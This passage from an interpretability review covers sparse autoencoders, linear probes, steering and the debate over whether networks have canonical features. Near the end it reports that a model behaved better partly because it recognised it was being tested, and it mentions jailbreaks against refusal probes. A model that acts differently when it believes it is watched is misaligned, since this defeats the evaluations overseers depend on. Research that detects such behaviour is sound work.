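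In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" responded instead, and its direction included a small component for the letter S. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked to name the first letter. If the researchers first took out the latent's S component, removing the latent had no significant effect, so the model relied on the absorbed component.

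Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They measured it only on words' first letters, where the right answer is known. The finding is still worrying for safety, because a latent that seems to track deception could fail to respond to a particular kind of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

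### Are latents the smallest parts?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether some size of SAE might yield the right list of features. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Adding them generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Others overlapped with existing latents and improved the reconstruction only when they replaced those latents. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

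A sparsity penalty can favour such combinations. If the data contain three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn a latent for each of the nine combinations and use just one. This is sparser, even though the six latents describe the data more simply.

Leask and colleagues looked for these hidden combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. In their example, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. According to Shi and colleagues, a dictionary of 2,304 such parts explained 55 per cent of the variance of 49,152 decoder vectors, using about four parts per vector.

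That is good evidence that the latents have internal structure, but weaker evidence that the network composes Einstein from those parts. Prieto and colleagues found that networks can give similar directions to features that often occur together, so a single, indivisible feature for Einstein could point partly in the direction of "scientist". Settling the matter would require showing that the network uses the parts separately, which an analysis of decoder vectors cannot do. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

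### The same data with a different seed

SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. They paired up the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of them. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight, and many of these had convincing explanations.

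How much SAEs disagree depends heavily on their design. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation. The older design, with a ReLU and a penalty on the total strength of the latents, was more stable. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. In a control by Leask and colleagues, two SAEs with only 3,072 latents agreed on 94 per cent of them, though by a looser criterion that compared only decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

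Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent had a close match in the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Training on ten times as much text (10 billion tokens) reduced the share of these unstable latents only to about 8 per cent.

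Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio to roughly offset how rarely unstable latents are active. Unstable latents more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, so stability depends on something the network has learned.

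Unstable latents from different seeds also occupied similar regions of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs can find the same region with each seed but divide it in different ways. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but divided it differently each time, and a latent from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. It is less clear whether this explains the real latents, because the region that GPT-2's unstable latents occupy is much less confined than a plane. Its effective dimension is around 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents. The researchers say their evidence does not prove that every unstable latent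 arises this way.

### Does instability mean that there are no true features?

SAE training can fail to recover a true list of features even when one exists, so these results don't show that networks have no true features, only more or less convenient descriptions. In the artificial experiments, Chanin and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all started with a known list of features, and SAE training still absorbed them, favored splitting them or divided them differently with each seed. Seeds can also disagree because the SAE's loss has many local optima, where training can get stuck.

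The same experiments can't show that language models have a true list, since the researchers put the features in themselves. The instability refutes a narrower claim, that the dictionary from one training run is the network's true list. It also affects Anthropic's original argument for cataloguing features, because a statement about every latent in one dictionary does not by itself cover every part of the computation. Another seed would have produced other latents to check.

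A better objective might reduce the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. But agreement between runs would not show that the network uses a latent, because a pattern in the text could lead every SAE to learn the same one.

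### Looking for parts in the weights

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that methods which decompose activations are likely to find features of the activations rather than of the model. Activations inherit much of their structure from the data, and the later layers may use only some of it. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE that used 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on the model's output beyond the first position in the text, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the output used two.

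Parameter decomposition tries to avoid the problem by dividing up the weights, which determine what the network does with its activations. Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey describe one version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ

each of which reads one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. For every input, an additional small network assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A component with importance 0 must therefore make no difference whether it is on, off or anywhere in between. A penalty on importance pushes the method to explain each input with as few components as possible.

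The method's components must add up to the original weights, so it cannot leave out part of the network the way an SAE leaves out part of an activation. It could still produce components that nobody understands. It also doesn't guarantee a unique set of components, because it minimises a loss from a random start, as SAE training does, and would need the same comparison between seeds. In the 2025 paper, the method recovered known mechanisms in small artificial networks, which is still far from decomposing a large language model.

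### Training networks to come apart

The other response is to change the network instead of the method. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so it has less opportunity to combine unrelated functions. The researchers treat the network's own neurons and channels as the units, so they don't have to learn a separate dictionary.

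They tested the models on simple Python tasks. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping performance at a set level, replacing each removed unit with its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Early neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string. A person can follow the whole computation and check it by removing its parts.

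In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao uses this work to argue that the field should not give up on full understanding. Gao thinks that knowing the mechanism would help most when a model's behaviour is consistent with two explanations, for example when researchers want to know whether it is scheming. Researchers can also measure progress towards full understanding by how simple their circuits are and how faithfully those circuits reproduce what the model does.

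The results show that a network can perform some tasks with parts that people understand when its training forces it to, but not that ordinary networks contain such parts. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To try to get around these limits, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with connections that translate between the activations of the two. Their results with this method were preliminary, and an explanation of the sparse model would hold for the dense one only if the translation were accurate.

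## Do good scores show that an SAE has found what the network learned?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. They measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how easily its latents can be explained, and how much the latents help with some task. Researchers can check such a score by computing it where there are no learned features to find, such as on a network with random weights. If the score is still high there, a high score on a trained network is poor evidence that the SAE has found what the network learned.

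### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
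- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it appeared.

Their main measure was an auto-interpretability score called fuzzing. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes an explanation of the latent. It then receives passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

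For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The random versions' reconstruction scores were also mostly closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse on fuzzing than the trained ones.

A random network can score well because it still passes on information about its input token. A latent that is active only on the word "whale" is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything about whales. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a single token and 3 bits for an even spread over eight. In trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if their latents became more abstract. In random models it was generally lower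 and did not rise. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, because it was also high in the control, where the latents meant nothing.

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs do so well on random networks. One is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose the embeddings have the form x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

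Wx = (WD)z

which is again a sparse sum of directions, now the columns of WD. The other is that random layers add such structure themselves. When the researchers passed word vectors or pure noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the inputs. They found some evidence for both causes and left open which matters more.

The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. That title could suggest that SAEs find features anywhere and so reveal nothing about training. The current title makes a narrower claim, about metrics. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs miss what training adds to a network. They also point out that an SAE on a random network may describe it correctly, since preserving the structure of the input is a simple kind of computation.

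Other comparisons did separate trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers, which fits the wider gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many language concepts are already rare in the input, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2, most of the latents that reappear across seeds vanish when the weights are random.

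In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a separate problem. The usual score is an average that gives every latent equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 50 are active on a typical token. If 20 latents that nobody can explain are each active on half of all tokens, they make up a fifth of the active latents on a typical token but only 0.2 per cent of the average. The team experimented with weighting latents by how often they are active instead.

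### Randomising the SAE instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the decoder vectors at random directions, and in another they did the same with the encoder vectors. In a third, called soft-frozen, the decoder vectors could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

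They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For probing, they picked the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as the language of a text, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. For editing, they replaced some latent values for one word with those for another. A successful edit might change the model's output for the country Paris is in from France to Japan, but leave its output for the language spoken there as French.

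According to the paper's summary, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The detailed results for one SAE design are less uniform:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
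| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 and the editing score of 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. With three seeds per SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

An edit with no effect would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. The random decoder's 0.55 is only about 0.05 above that baseline, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is about 0.22 above it. In a later layer of the same model, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

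Only the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on editing, and its decoder vectors are not fully random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Each decoder vector can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers required a similarity of 0.95 to the starting direction, which limits the perpendicular component to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

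The probing result is stronger evidence against the metric. Even with a random encoder, the best of 73,728 latents classified concepts with 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a very large dictionary will contain some latents that match a concept by chance. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and propose requiring new designs to beat these baselines clearly.

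### Data with known features

A more direct test is to build activations from known features and see whether an SAE recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 features along random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

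The features in these data are so crowded that the 20 active ones together disturb the readout of any other feature by about half the strength of a typical active one. Dozens of inactive features would therefore appear active. But TopK's success shows that SAE training can still find the directions, and the other designs failed even though the data fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly.

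In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be true of real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

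*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". The benchmark scores each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

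Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit, the design that reconstructed the data best, was among the worst at recovering features. When the researchers squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, it reconstructed the data better but recovered the features less well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training rather than the linear representation hypothesis. This is true of their data, where the hypothesis holds by construction. In real networks, the SAEs could be flawed and the hypothesis could also be false. The experiment does show that an SAE's failure on a language model is not, by itself, evidence against linear features, because SAEs fail in similar ways when every feature is linear. The SAEs in this test were deliberately given only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents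 than the model has features.

### What a linear probe can show

If SAEs are unreliable, researchers can look for a feature directly with a linear probe. They collect examples with and without some property, then fit a weighted sum of the activation values to predict which examples have it. Many claims that networks represent a property linearly are based on the success of such probes.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that this evidence is weak. A wide random network computes many different curved functions of its input. With enough of them, some weighted sum will closely approximate almost any smooth function of the input, including the property the probe is meant to find. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 neurons wide.

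Real vision models did not reach that extreme. Probes on the image model DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, explaining 88 per cent of the variance. Probes on an untrained copy explained 33 per cent, or 66 per cent when better tuned. Training clearly helped, but without testing the untrained copy, a researcher might have credited all of the probe's success to learning.

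Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests:

- **Reverse prediction:** how much of the activation's variance do the properties predict? For DINOv3 the answer was 18 per cent, against 2 per cent for the untrained copy.
- **Concentration:** do the properties account for the directions in which activations vary most? They did so much more in the trained model.
- **Transfer:** does a probe fitted to one drawing style work on another? The correlation with the true positions was 0.65 for the trained model and 0.23 for the untrained one.

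A network that organised its activations mainly around these properties would score near the maximum on all three, and the trained models fell well short. But the linear representation hypothesis does not require such high scores, because if an activation is a sum of thousands of sparse features, any dozen of them may account for little of its variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their first two tests give too little weight to sparse features and to features in superposition. Their results weaken one common argument for linear features but are not much evidence against the features themselves.

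Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength. The weakest claim is that the activations contain the feature, and the strongest is that the feature explains how the network computes its output. A successful probe supports only the weaker claims. To support the stronger ones, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Detecting harmful requests

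Google DeepMind's team tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting users' harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAE latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a few latents should not rely on accidental patterns in the training examples, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on new data sets and jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get around a model's refusals.

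Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents fitted them, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The latents did help the researchers notice a formatting difference between the harmful and harmless examples, which they then corrected.

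Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts, or that the model may have the concept and the SAE may have failed to learn it. Either way, the SAE did not give them what they needed for this task.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment does not test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might offer no advantage, because a classifier that depends on few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. He would prefer experiments in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one implied that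 the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

The objection does not apply to another of the team's experiments, in which they trained ordinary linear probes, with no limit on the number of latents, on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. This is a shortcoming of the SAE rather than evidence against linearity, because a linear probe could read the missing information from the original activations.

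The team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority because of several disappointing results, including other groups' work on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and because of known defects such as absorption. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* similarly reports that early advantages for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found strong baselines. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

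### Steering with better-chosen latents

One of the disappointing results came from AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Steering means changing a model's activations to influence its output, for example by fixing a baseball latent at a high value so that the model mentions baseball. In AxBench, a language model rates how fluent the output is, how well it follows the user's instruction and how well it includes the concept. SAEs did worse than several simpler methods, including prompting the model to mention the concept.

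In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that badly labelled latents were partly to blame. They matched latents of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on labels written by a language model. They kept the best 50 matches per site and chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

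On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They still did worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

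The researchers normally selected latents partly by checking how strongly each one affected the model's output. When they left that check out, steering became only slightly worse. Latents chosen just because they were active on posts about a topic could also make the model write about it. This supports the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions the network uses, and it gives more reason to trust those latents' labels than an explanation score would. Since the researchers selected the best matches, we can learn little from this about a typical latent or the rest of the network.

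### The pragmatic camp

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended their conclusion about SAEs to the aims of the field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on specific safety problems, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which resemble the problems they ultimately care about.

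The essay presents SAEs as a cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but could not tell what a somewhat smaller error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from tasks with clear outcomes. They think that SAEs are a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but that researchers who already know what they want to find do better to collect examples of it.

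One of their main examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The researchers used this direction successfully without knowing most of what else the model was computing.

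Google DeepMind describes ambitious work as one bet among several and does not say it should stop, but the team wants to judge it by results on tasks rather than by reconstruction error. Gao expects full understanding to matter most where behaviour alone cannot distinguish between explanations. But success on tasks would not show whether networks consist of features. A rough set of directions can be useful even if much of the network works differently, and a correct list of features might be no better than a probe at spotting harmful requests.

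Marks accepts part of the pragmatic case. Marks thinks many people were interested in SAEs as a step towards making models safe by listing all their features, and that those people "probably do have a big update to make". Marks never expected SAEs to provide such a list, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.
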